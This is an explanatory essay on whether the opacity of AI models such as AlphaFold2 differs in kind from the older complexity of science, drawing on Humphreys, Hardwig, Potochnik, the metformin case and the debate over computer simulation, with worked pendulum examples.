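# Does the opacity of AI models differ in kind from the complexity of science?

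## What is being disputed?

An AI model is opaque when people can use its outputs but cannot follow how it produces them, or cannot say what it has learned. Many models that scientists now rely on are opaque in this sense, and philosophers of science disagree about whether this is a new problem or more of an old one. A standard example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that curl up into specific folds, and the fold often determines what the protein does. According to Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, roughly 300,000 structures are known from experiment, and AI has predicted over 200 million. Two of AlphaFold2's developers received a Nobel Prize in 2024. Yet *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) observes that the program makes its predictions without revealing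 the principles behind their success.

A common objection to attaching much importance to the opacity of AI models is that science has always been beyond most people. Someone with no training in physics cannot follow a paper on quantum field theory, and a chemist may do little better. Science reaches the public through popularisations, which restate specialist knowledge for non-specialists and have always been approximate. Teachers, for example, draw atoms as little solar systems and describe genes as blueprints. On this view, an AI model that nobody can read merely puts experts in the position everyone else was already in.

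On the continuity view, the opacity of AI models is more of what science has always contained and differs at most in degree. Several researchers and philosophers have said something close to this. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called the state of AI research nothing new in the history of science, since many fields have gone through a phase of trial and error without overall understanding (Quanta Magazine, 2021). Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, points out that human minds are often opaque to each other and even to themselves. *Of opaque oracles* claims in its subtitle that dependence on AI in science "poses no novel problems" for social epistemology, the study of how people come to know things through one another.

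The claim that this objection is meant to answer is narrower than "AI is hard to understand". It has two halves. Some AI models are accurate, which suggests that they have picked up something true about their subject; and yet no person can read what they have picked up, or argue for it or against it. *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* defends the first half by borrowing an old argument about science. Philosophers have long held that the predictive success of scientific theories is best explained by their being approximately true. If that reasoning is sound, the paper contends, it also supports the conclusion that systems like AlphaFold2 accurately represent critical aspects of what they predict. For the second half, the clearest statement is in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), which warns of theories that predict correctly but lack the kind of reasoning that would let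 scientists argue about them, extend them, or know when they break. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has called his field's lack of understanding of its own creations "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", in a passage that Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* quotes. The position that accurate but illegible AI models pose a problem of a new kind is the difference view. ("Legible" here means expressible in concepts that a trained person can grasp and use.)

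These statements are about different things. LeCun was speaking about a research field and Amodei about engineers and their products, while *Of opaque oracles* discusses when scientists may rely on a tool. Both sides could therefore be right about different matters, and it helps to begin with what a trained model is.

### How a neural network is trained

A neural network is a large calculation made of many small ones. Its units, called artificial neurons, sit in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. Suppose a unit receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1. The sum is 1 − 3 = −2. A common choice of function turns every negative sum into 0, so this unit passes 0 to the next layer. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Networks typically have millions of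 them, and the largest have trillions, according to *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024).

Training is the search for good weights. The developers start from more or less random ones and feed in examples for which they already have the answer, say amino acid chains whose structures laboratories have measured. The network's output will at first be nonsense. A formula called the loss function turns the gap between the output and the recorded answer into a single number, *L*, and a procedure called backpropagation works out how *L* would change if each weight were slightly larger. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the loss smaller:

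new weight = old weight − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over a huge number of examples. The developers then test the network on examples they held back, and if it does well on those, they have reason to expect it to do well on similar cases. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) describes this process as an automated search for a function that approximates the unknown function behind the data.

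A network's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can print them, change them, or redo any single multiplication by hand. Duede therefore grants that such networks are fully transparent in a straightforward mathematical sense. But people lack an interpretation of the numbers in terms of the subject being modelled. In a formula that estimates the price of a house as 50,000 euros plus 3,000 euros for each square metre of floor, the 3,000 has an obvious meaning, because whoever wrote the formula decided that it multiplies floor area. A weight of 0.137 between two units deep inside a network has no obvious meaning, because nobody decided what either unit stands for. The model contains, as Buijsman and Durán put it, no explicit representations of physical quantities.

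A trained model may contain implicit knowledge of its subject. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), networks trained only on protein sequences come to encode facts about protein structure and function that no one supplied. Researchers have to infer these facts afterwards by analysing the trained network, and they don't yet know how to do this for networks with billions of weights. A model's representation is what it encodes about its subject and uses to produce its outputs. Representations are hard to read largely because the networks are so big, but size is apparently not the only reason. Boge notes that even in rather small networks, which a person could inspect in full, it is not initially clear what the individual units contribute.

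### Opaque to whom?

The usual definitions of opacity come from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote them for computer simulations as part of a wider argument that computing moves people away from the centre of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know everything about it that matters in this way.

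Both definitions are relative to a person. An electron microscope is opaque to a biologist who has never asked how it forms an image, but it may not be opaque to her colleague, and it may stop being opaque to her later. Essential opacity is not relative to a time, since waiting will not help, but it is still relative to a person. A being that could do a trillion multiplications in its head could easily survey some processes that are essentially opaque to every human. Boge and Paul Grünke therefore added a further level, fundamental opacity, for processes whose relevant elements no being can know in full. When writers call a model "opaque" without saying to whom, Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, suggests reading them as meaning opaque to a human being, or a scientist, with average abilities.

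Beisbart also objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a process are relevant, or what it takes to know one. This matters for neural networks, where the relevant elements could be the individual multiplications or what the network has learned from its data. No human can go through all the multiplications, but it is doubtful that each one matters. A person could also, in principle, know every weight without knowing what the network has learned.

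### Hard subjects, hidden methods and unreadable results

People who say "nobody understands it" may be complaining about a subject, a method or a result. General relativity is a hard subject that takes years to learn, but people do learn it, and they can then write the theory down, teach it and argue about it. Most of the objection's points about science and the public concern this kind of difficulty.

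A climate simulation is a different case, because even the people who built it cannot see how the method reaches its result. The computation has more relevant steps than a human can follow, as *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains. The result may still be easy to understand, as in Beisbart's example that the sea will rise by 0.44 metres over some period. Some mathematics done with AI looks similar. The mathematician Terence Tao has compared an AI that finds a proof to a helicopter that sets someone down at the destination without the journey. Schliesser takes this to be opacity in Humphreys' sense. But mathematicians can check the proof once it is written out.

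Another issue is results that may not be expressible in human concepts at all. In a 2017 passage that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes, Humphreys and Ramón Alvarado suggested that a network's representations may have features that match no familiar concept, and that some may be "permanently unknowable". The physicist Mario Krenn expects that computers will fairly soon produce solutions in his field that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", as Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports, but he thinks further tools could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Boge similarly distinguishes not knowing how a network learns from not knowing what it has learned. The difference view is a claim about results that people cannot understand, so pointing out that physics is hard, or that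 simulations are too long to check, is not enough to answer it. But showing that a method is opaque does not prove that its results cannot be understood.

The continuity view and the difference view disagree about only one of the three sources of opacity in algorithms that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. These are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training in the people affected, and a mismatch between how a machine-learning system optimises over very many variables and how people reason. The dispute is about the mismatch, because it remains even when a company publishes every weight and the reader is an expert. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, illustrates secrecy with a bank that will not tell an applicant how its algorithm decides on loans. A court order could end that secrecy, and a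 programming course could remedy much of the lack of training. *From inference to prediction* (2026) still separates "technical" from "commercial" opacity along Burrell's lines.

### What "different in kind" could mean

Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This makes opacity a matter of degree, so an AI model could be far more opaque than a pocket calculator without differing from it in kind. A difference in kind would require some yes-or-no question whose answer is different for ordinary science and for AI models. Four such questions are central to the literature and can serve as tests.

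1. Does anyone hold the accurate account? A biologist who cannot explain her microscope depends on engineers who can, whereas with many AI applications, Koskinen argues, not even the developers fully grasp how the instrument works.
2. Could effort close the gap? A person who cannot follow general relativity can take a degree in physics, but no degree will enable anyone to check every step of a climate simulation by hand.
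3. Do people derive the simplified versions from the accurate account? A physicist who tells a class that planets move in ellipses has left the planets' pull on one another out of Newton's theory and can calculate the error, while a simple model that someone fits to a network's outputs may match them without reflecting how the network reached them.
4. Can people dispute the claim by reasons? A mathematician who doubts a theorem can look for the line where the proof fails, but a doctor who doubts a network's reading of a scan may have only its record of past errors to go on.

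A case passes a test if the answer is yes. The difference view requires AI models to fail at least one test that science before AI passed, so one can dispute it in two ways. The first is to argue that AI models pass too, perhaps with more work. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers that people "can't – or don't – understand". This first argument is stronger if "don't" is the correct verb, because more work might then lead to understanding. The second is to argue that science was already failing the same test before AI. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues this about reasons, noting that human scientists cannot reliably introspect their own reasoning either. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, similarly notes that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in entirely human empirical science.

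The tests can also disagree about a given case. Nobody can survey all the steps of a climate simulation, but its makers wrote down the equations it starts from, and other climate scientists can challenge these one at a time. Nobody can state the rule that leads from a protein's amino acid chain to the fold AlphaFold2 predicts, but each predicted fold is an ordinary arrangement of atoms, and a laboratory can measure the protein and find the prediction wrong. Boge's verdict is also split, since he regards the uncertainty about what an AI has learned as a new dimension of opacity but denies that AI has made opacity any deeper than it could already be.

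## How demanding and approximate was science before AI?

Supporters of the continuity view can argue, with many examples, that science already failed the four tests before AI. Physicists sign papers that none of them could check alone, doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and textbooks contain many formulas that their authors know to be false.

### Papers that no author can check alone

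A 1983 particle physics paper on how often a beam of high-energy light produces particles containing the charm quark had 99 authors. One of them, the physicist William Bugg, explained to Hardwig how they did the work, and Hardwig describes it in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events that looked interesting and ended up with 47 that showed charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years analysing its third of the data.

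Hardwig gives the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, and reports that many contributors to such a paper will not even know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have revised the theory in light of the result. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. He grants that the example is extreme, though less so within particle physics. Of 42 particle physics articles that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months of 1983, five had more than 40 authors and only five had a single author. Collaborations have grown much larger since then. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors.

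Suppose that Anna has evidence for a claim and Ben has none, but Ben knows enough about her training and research to have good reason to think that she has it. Hardwig argues that Ben can then rationally believe the claim, even if he could not follow Anna's evidence. But Ben's reasons are not themselves evidence for the claim, since the case for it is no stronger after he hears of Anna's work than it was before. In a large experiment, many researchers depend on each other in this way. One physicist establishes that the detector works, another counts the events, and a third relies on both to calculate the result. If nobody has all the evidence, it is unclear who knows the result. According to Hardwig, we can either accept that a person may know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or say that the community knows it and no individual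 does.

People outside the field depend on others even more. Hardwig, who had struggled with first-year calculus, thought he might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity, however much time he gave it. He also thought that laypeople may raise objections to an expert's view but must let experts judge whether those objections are any good. So long before AI, laypeople often could not obtain the evidence for a scientific claim even with effort, and they could not effectively dispute the claim with reasons either.

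### An old consequence of the division of labour

In *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, Schliesser finds Humphreys' kind of opacity in the eighteenth century. Adam Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that the number of people who contribute to an ordinary labourer's few possessions "exceeds all computation". Schliesser reads him as saying that nobody in a rich country can survey all the steps that lead from raw materials and labour to finished goods. Smith's pin factory is a misleading example here, because an owner could watch much of that work under one roof. The theologian William Paley used the same phrase in 1802 about the contrivances of nature. He was arguing against atheists, but he shared their assumption that nature runs on a vast number of hidden mechanisms.

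The first designers of computers did not worry about opacity, although opacity is older than computers. Schliesser thinks an example in an 1832 book by Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculating engines, helps explain why. During the French Revolution Gaspard de Prony, who had read Smith, organised the calculation of giant mathematical tables by dividing the work among many human computers, each of whom needed to understand only one step. A leading mathematician could still survey the whole, at least in principle, and Babbage modelled his engine on this arrangement. Early computing was therefore a division of labour that one well-educated person could oversee, unlike Smith's economy.

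People tend to stop inspecting how a device works once it does its job, even when they could in principle keep looking. The sociologist Bruno Latour called this blackboxing. He wrote that scientific and technical work becomes "invisible by its own success", and concluded that science and technology grow more opaque the more they succeed. Few people who read a thermometer, for example, know how much argument it took to settle on a temperature scale. They look at the reading, and have reason to ask about the rest only when the thermometer breaks or gives a suspicious result.

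Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, extends the argument to large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. He thinks they add new sources of opacity and intensify old ones. Neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an output in real time. When an organisation builds a language model into its procedures, the model also displaces steps that people could once survey, and managers then redesign the procedures around it. But governments have long had to manage this sort of ignorance. Rulers set up bureaucracies partly because they could not be everywhere at once. The bureaucracies then became opaque too, so states also needed auditors and courts. Schliesser concludes that language models do not create a new kind of governance problem.

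He does think that AI models make it harder to learn from failures. Investigators of a plane crash work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder to the cause, but when a failure involves a language model, they may be unable to tell which instructions or internal states led to the bad output. His conclusion is about governing institutions, though, and it could be correct even if AI models raise a new problem about knowledge.

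### Why scientists keep false assumptions

Division of labour explains why individuals know so little of science. But experts' own accounts are also often approximate, in large part because of idealisation, the use of deliberately false simplifications. Mapping Ignorance's *Misunderstanding idealization, truth, and understanding (1)* (2024) quotes the philosopher Angela Potochnik, who defines idealisations as assumptions that people make "without regard for whether they are true", often knowing that they are false.

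The ideal gas law, for example, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It assumes that a gas consists of points without size that exert no forces on one another. No real gas is like this, but the law is approximately right for many gases. The van der Waals equation accounts for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. Yet scientists still use the ideal gas law to explain things, as Potochnik points out in *Abandoning Veritism*, so the reason cannot be that they know of nothing better.

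She thinks such assumptions help because they are false. Biologists use game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to explain why cooperation arises among creatures as different as bacteria and people. They assume that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, which leaves out how organisms inherit their traits. Adding the genetics would make the explanation more accurate for one species but would hide the pattern that species shares with the others. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls assumptions like these felicitous falsehoods. *True Enough* (Elgin 2004) describes them as "true enough" because they help people see features that the model shares with the facts. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin 2022) adds that scientists should neglect the details a model leaves out, since too much information hides the pattern.

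Some critics whom Potochnik discusses reject this. Michael Strevens holds that idealisations show which factors make no difference to the outcome, and Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa hold that the falsehoods are merely convenient. But both camps agree that idealisations are valuable in explaining things, and the continuity view depends only on that point. Its supporters can also point out that, even before AI, models could be useful for prediction without providing understanding. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Idealization and the Aims of Science* mentions Potochnik's example of a set of climate models with differing assumptions, which might be useful for predicting the climate but not for understanding the mechanics of climate change.

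Scientists can sometimes tell exactly how far their simplifications are from the truth, which matters to anyone who thinks AI is different.

### A worked example: the pendulum

The popular account of the pendulum is that every swing takes the same time, however wide it is. Textbooks give a formula for that time, the period:

*T*₀ = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

Here *L* is the length of the pendulum and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared. A pendulum one metre long should take 2.01 seconds to swing across and back. Wider swings take longer, but the formula does not include the width of the swing, so the textbook has the same error as the popular account.

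The textbook formula for a pendulum's period relies on an approximation. When the pendulum is at an angle φ from the vertical, the force pulling it back is proportional to sin φ. Textbooks replace sin φ with φ itself, measured in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees), because this makes the equation easy to solve. At 20 degrees, φ is 0.349 and sin φ is 0.342, so the real pull is about 2% weaker than the assumed one, and the pendulum swings more slowly than the formula predicts.

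To find out how much slower, one can avoid the false step and start from the conservation of energy. If θ is the largest angle that the pendulum reaches, its rate of turning at any smaller angle φ satisfies

(dφ/d*t*)² = (2*g*/*L*)(cos φ − cos θ)

Solving this for d*t*, adding up the time from the lowest point to the highest and multiplying by four gives the whole period. After a change of variable it reads

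*T* = 4√(*L*/*g*) × ∫ d*u* / √(1 − *k*² sin² *u*), with *u* running from 0 to π/2 and *k* = sin(θ/2)

This integral has no solution in elementary functions, but for moderate swings *k*² sin² *u* is small, and 1/√(1 − *x*) is close to 1 + *x*/2 when *x* is small. The average of sin² *u* over the range is one half. The integral is therefore about (π/2)(1 + *k*²/4), and since *k* is close to θ/2,

*T* ≈ 2π√(*L*/*g*) × (1 + θ²/16)

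This is the textbook formula multiplied by a correction. For a swing of 20 degrees on each side, the true period is longer by 0.349²/16, or about 0.8%. A clock designed with the textbook formula for that swing would lose about eleven minutes a day. For a swing of 60 degrees, the true period is about 7% longer.

The integral is still an idealisation, because it describes a pendulum with a weightless string and no air around it. Physicists can estimate the errors from these assumptions too. A student who doubts the popular account can check it against the textbook, and can check the textbook by finding the line where φ replaced sin φ and calculating the error this introduces. So the simplified versions do derive from the more accurate one.

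Not all of science is this orderly. Potochnik (2014), in *Idealization and the Limits of Science*, calls idealisations "rampant and unchecked", meaning that they occur throughout the best scientific representations and that scientists make little effort to remove them or control their influence. A biologist who assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success cannot correct for this with a term as simple as θ²/16. But she knows which of her assumptions is false, and if someone challenges it, she can turn to a model with more realistic inheritance.

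### Is there a line between science and its popular versions?

Hilgartner (1990), in *The dominant view of popularization*, denies that anyone can draw a line between genuine scientific knowledge and popularised science. The usual view of popularisation needs this line, because it holds that scientists first produce genuine knowledge and popularisers then pass a simplified form of it to the public, so that any difference between the two is a loss. He argues that counting only what scientists tell each other in scientific settings does not settle the matter, because expertise has many gradations and scientists communicate in many kinds of settings. Precision does not settle it either, because it is a matter of degree. Counting only the first report of a new fact also fails, because a finding becomes an accepted fact only after repeated tests and argument, and even a single paper may state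 its finding in several different ways.

Hilgartner also asks who benefits from the distinction. Experts decide what to leave out and which metaphors to use, and they often simplify to win over funders, investors or the public. They also decide which simplifications count as appropriate and which as distortions, so a journalist who accurately repeats what a scientist told her may still be told she has distorted the science. *Discourse Studies of Scientific Popularization* surveys later research that also rejects the view that popularization is one-way simplification.

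This supports the continuity view. If a specialist paper and a newspaper story differ only in degree, simplified explanations of AI models might belong on the same scale. But people can compare two versions of a claim even where no sharp border separates them. A physicist can compare the popular account of the pendulum with the integral and say at what angle the popular account becomes seriously misleading, but she needs access to the more accurate version to do so.

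### Does somebody always hold the parts?

Supporters of the difference view can reply that, in most of these examples, some person or group understood each part. None of the 99 physicists could vouch for the whole paper, but for each number in it, someone could explain how the team had obtained it. Weavers understand weaving, even though no one can survey the whole of Smith's economy. Engineers can usually open Latour's black boxes when they need to. Hardwig's own account requires something similar, because he holds that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the necessary evidence. If the chain ends in an AI model, there may be nobody who can say what the model has learned.

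D. S. Battistoli made a similar point in a comment on Schliesser's essay. A ruler puzzled by something his bureaucracy has done can send an auditor to find out why, and the reasons can in principle be discovered even if the officials lie or forget. As far as anyone knows, Battistoli added, no auditor could map how a language model produced its outputs. Schliesser was sympathetic but did not want to rule out that people will find ways to audit the internal steps. He also agreed with another commenter, Kenny Easwaran, that relying on language models involves much the same opacity as relying on human experts. Human organisations may also lose the people who understood part of a system. Schliesser mentioned databases built for transparency that almost nobody can now maintain.

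Medicine is a more serious difficulty for the reply, because the missing part was often something nobody had ever known. Metformin, the main drug for type 2 diabetes, has been widely used since the mid-twentieth century and was the second most prescribed medicine in the United States in 2023, according to ScienceAlert's *Diabetes drug used for more than 60 years*. Most accounts describe how it works as not fully understood, and Bailey, Gwilt and Brand remark in *Metformin* that this is true of almost any drug.

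*Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control* (Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers have always had an explanation of how metformin works but have kept changing it. Before the 1990s they thought that the drug mainly made tissues such as muscle and gut use more glucose. Better measurements then persuaded most of them that it mainly stopped the liver from making glucose, and they suggested that it did so by blocking complex I, a large group of proteins that cells need to produce energy. But this takes a concentration of metformin that patients on normal doses reach only in the intestines. Doctors had also noticed that the drug made the gut absorb so much glucose that it could hide tumours on a common type of cancer scan. By the early 2010s they were routinely taking patients off metformin before the scan, without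 knowing why it had this effect.

Sebo and colleagues tested whether metformin acts in the gut by breeding mice whose intestinal lining contained a yeast enzyme that can stand in for complex I and that metformin does not block. The drug increased the gut's uptake of glucose in ordinary mice but not in the altered ones. This is good evidence that metformin acts in the gut in mice, and data from patients suggest the same in people. But the gut may not account for the drug's whole effect in people. *Beyond the Liver* reviews evidence that metformin also acts through the brain, though no one has yet shown this mechanism directly in humans.

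For decades, no one knew why metformin worked. The ethicist Alex John London used cases like this in 2019 to defend opaque AI in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Doctors have also sometimes harmed patients by relying on theories that did offer an explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an operation that removes as much tissue as possible, because they believed it would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. London concluded that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems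 against that charge.

Metformin refutes the claim that in science somebody always has the accurate account. But it resembles an AI model less than it first appears to, because a tablet encodes nothing about diabetes. While nobody understood the drug, people lacked knowledge about the body, rather than having an accurate account they could not read. Ordinary research has been narrowing that gap. Doctors also relied on the claim that metformin lowers blood sugar, which anybody could understand and a trial could have refuted.

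London has an example that comes closer. When a patient differs from the people in the clinical trials, perhaps because she is older or has several illnesses, her doctor has to judge whether a treatment will still suit her. London says this judgement relies on associations in the neural network inside the doctor's head, which other people often cannot inspect. Asking the doctor for reasons may not help much, since people can rationalise a decision afterwards without revealing why they made it. An experienced doctor's brain may therefore hold something true about patients that nobody, including the doctor, can read. However, the difference view is about models whose accuracy people have measured, and London concedes that it may be unclear whether the doctor's implicit model is accurate, or whether an equally qualified colleague would reach the same conclusion.

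## Did computer simulation already raise the same question?

Philosophers had much the same argument about computer simulation before deep learning became common. In the 1990s and early 2000s, several writers said that simulation was unlike anything in the existing philosophy of science and called for a new one. The historian Peter Galison placed it "at once nowhere and everywhere on the usual methodological map". Frigg and Reiss disagreed in a 2009 *Synthese* paper, *The Philosophy of Simulation: Hot New Issues or Same Old Stew?*, and concluded that simulation raised mostly familiar philosophical problems. Humphreys, one of their main targets, replied in the same issue of the journal.

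Scientists use computer simulation when they cannot solve a model's equations with pen and paper. The computer works out an approximate solution step by step. Frigg and Reiss agreed with Humphreys' 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* that computational science is a "significant and permanent addition to the methods of science", but they doubted that simulation raises new philosophical problems. They thought the new problems were mostly mathematical or psychological, and the philosophical ones were variants of problems about models and experiments in general.

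### The claims for novelty

Frigg and Reiss sorted other writers' claims for simulation into four kinds. The metaphysical claim is that simulations create parallel worlds in which people can experiment under better conditions than in the real one. Frigg and Reiss accepted this in a modest sense, since a modeller studies a stand-in and then applies her conclusions to the thing she cares about. But researchers also use stand-ins when they give mice cancer to learn about smoking in humans, as do engineers when they put a small wing in a wind tunnel to learn about a large one. Humphreys agreed with them on this point and said he had never held the metaphysical claim.

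The epistemic claim is that simulations need a new theory of knowledge. The philosopher Eric Winsberg had supported it with three observations. Modellers start from a theory and work down to a particular case, they often simulate cases where they have little data to check the results against, and they add approximations that may contradict the theory. Frigg and Reiss reply that people do all this without computers. The liquid drop model of the atomic nucleus, for example, contains fudge factors, and physicists can work through it with a pencil. Building a model in this way also doesn't make its results trustworthy. Economists built their "real business cycle" models like this, and few people trust them. Winsberg replied that he meant a weaker claim, that a good theory of what makes simulations trustworthy would have to account for these features. Frigg and Reiss agreed, but thought philosophers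 could have learned the same thing from ordinary models.

According to the methodological claim, simulation lies between theory and experiment. Read literally, this might mean that simulations are more reliable than theoretical models and less reliable than experiments. Frigg and Reiss knew of only one argument for that reading, from Mary Morgan, who held that inferences are safer when the stand-in is made of the same material as the real thing. Her example was a computer model of a cow's hip bone, which researchers had assembled from photographs of thin slices of a real one. But a stand-in made of the same material can still behave differently. The walls of a wind tunnel cause turbulence that does not occur in the open air, and a uranium bomb that is too small will not explode. A simple mechanical model, by contrast, predicts the stability of the human ankle well from its geometry alone.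 The claim could also mean, less literally, that simulation mixes theory with experiment or connects them. Frigg and Reiss accept both readings but point out that thought experiments also mix the two, and that philosophers had already described ordinary models as mediators between theory and the world.

The semantic claim is that simulations relate to the world in a new way. Frigg and Reiss answer it with the example of a double pendulum.

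### A new problem that the sceptics concede

Frigg and Reiss treat the computing as a separate matter. A computer stores each number to a fixed number of digits, so it rounds at every step, and its answer may drift from the true solution. They think how far it drifts is a hard question, but one for mathematicians.

Frigg and Reiss do accept one new problem, which they credit to Winsberg. If people can solve a model exactly and its prediction is wrong, then at least one of its assumptions is wrong, unless someone made an algebra mistake. If a simulation's prediction is wrong, the fault may instead lie in the program's approximations. Modellers usually test the model and the program together by comparing the output with known cases. Even a good match leaves doubt, because errors in the model and the calculation can cancel out. When a simulation works, they write, "we don't know why", which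 makes it riskier to use in situations where there is no data.

They see this as a version of an old problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out a century earlier that an experiment tests many assumptions together, so a failure does not show which of them is false. But they grant that the problem is new in modelling and has no general solution, which is a larger concession than their conclusion suggests. Someone who thinks AI opacity differs in kind could say almost the same about a neural network that predicts well for reasons nobody knows.

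### Humphreys' reply

Humphreys thought Frigg and Reiss had missed the main novelty, which is that computing pushes people away from the centre of knowledge. Philosophers from Locke and Hume onwards had written about human knowledge, and philosophers of science had assumed that humans do the science. He argued that machines are now better authorities than people in a growing number of fields. This creates what he called the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate scientific methods that go beyond their own abilities. People have always had to understand the world from a human point of view, but they used to do so with theories and diagrams that suited human minds, whereas simulations also have to suit the computer.

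Humphreys distinguished two scenarios. In the hybrid scenario, machines carry out part of the science and people have to deal with the results. In the automated scenario, machines carry out all of it, and human abilities no longer limit the form a theory or calculation can take. He found the automated scenario more interesting philosophically, but he expected science to remain hybrid in the near term and confined his reply to that case.

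His main complaint is that Frigg and Reiss never mention opacity. He says that before the 1940s, scientists could not automate the process of getting from a theory to its applications in a way that made parts of it inaccessible to humans. He acknowledges a parallel with large collaborations, in which no one person understands everything, but says that the sources of opacity are very different. He does not explain how they differ. Presumably the difference is that when one of Hardwig's 99 physicists could not follow a step, another physicist had carried it out, whereas no person carries out the steps of a simulation.

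Some simulations also produce patterns that their makers did not put in. In an agent-based simulation, the programmer gives many simple agents a few rules and lets them interact, and scientists may then need new concepts to describe the outcome. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it would produce. Readers could have a tape with every digit correct and still learn nothing they wanted to know, so this opacity has little to do with checking the arithmetic.

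Humphreys raises three further issues. The first is the difference between what a model means and how people apply it. People may know what every symbol in a theory stands for and still be unable to derive a prediction from it. The second is time. A weather model that would need a million years to run is no use for forecasting, even if it is correct, so philosophers who study prediction cannot ignore the speed of computers. The third is the gap between what people can do in principle and in practice. Quantum mechanics in principle fixes the energy levels of any molecule, but chemists can calculate them directly only for the smallest ones. For the rest they use approximations, which they choose partly according to what their computers can handle. Frigg and Reiss had imagined a future computer that calculates everything "in no time at all", which Humphreys called a philosophical fantasy.

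### The double pendulum

A double pendulum is a pendulum with a hinge partway down. If someone locks the hinge, it swings like an ordinary pendulum. If the hinge is free, the lower part can whip around in ways that are very hard to predict. Take two light rods of length *L*, with equal weights at the hinge and at the bottom end, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the angles of the upper and lower rods from the vertical. Without friction, the equations of motion are

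2φ₁″ + φ₂″ cos(φ₁ − φ₂) + (φ₂′)² sin(φ₁ − φ₂) + 2(*g*/*L*) sin φ₁ = 0

φ₂″ + φ₁″ cos(φ₁ − φ₂) − (φ₁′)² sin(φ₁ − φ₂) + (*g*/*L*) sin φ₂ = 0

One dash marks how fast an angle is changing, and two dashes mark how fast that rate is changing. Nobody has a general formula that gives the angles at a later time. Instead, a computer uses the equations to work out the accelerations from the present angles and speeds, moves everything forward by perhaps a thousandth of a second, and repeats. At that step size, ten seconds of swinging takes 10,000 steps. Small errors can grow quickly. If they grew tenfold every second, an initial error of a billionth of a degree would become ten degrees after ten seconds.

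Frigg and Reiss argue that freeing the hinge does not change how the equations relate to the world. The symbols for the angles still stand for angles. If a mathematician defined new functions and showed that they solve the equations, they say, this would be an important advance in mathematics, but nobody would have to rethink how the model represents the pendulum. Humphreys replies that such a solution would change the relation between model and world, because it would remove the opacity between the equations and the prediction.

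Something like this has already happened to the ordinary pendulum. Mathematicians named the integral for its exact period the complete elliptic integral of the first kind, and studied it. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a fast way to calculate it. His method starts with the numbers 1 and cos(θ/2), where θ is the widest angle of the swing, and repeatedly replaces them with their average and the square root of their product until the two numbers agree. The exact period is the textbook period divided by the number they settle on. For a swing of 20 degrees, the pair begins as 1 and 0.98481, becomes 0.99240 and 0.99237 after one round, and settles on 0.99239. This refines the earlier estimate of the textbook formula's error from about 0.8% to 0.77%.

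As Frigg and Reiss would expect, Gauss's method did not change what *L* and *g* stand for. But it let a person with a pencil follow the whole calculation from the equation to the prediction, which is the change Humphreys cares about. He is too confident that a solution would always bring this change, because a solution removes opacity only if people can also work with it. In 1912 Karl Sundman found a series that solves almost every case of the three-body problem of how bodies such as the sun, the earth and the moon move under one another's gravity. The series needs so many terms that astronomers cannot use it, and they still calculate the orbits step by step.

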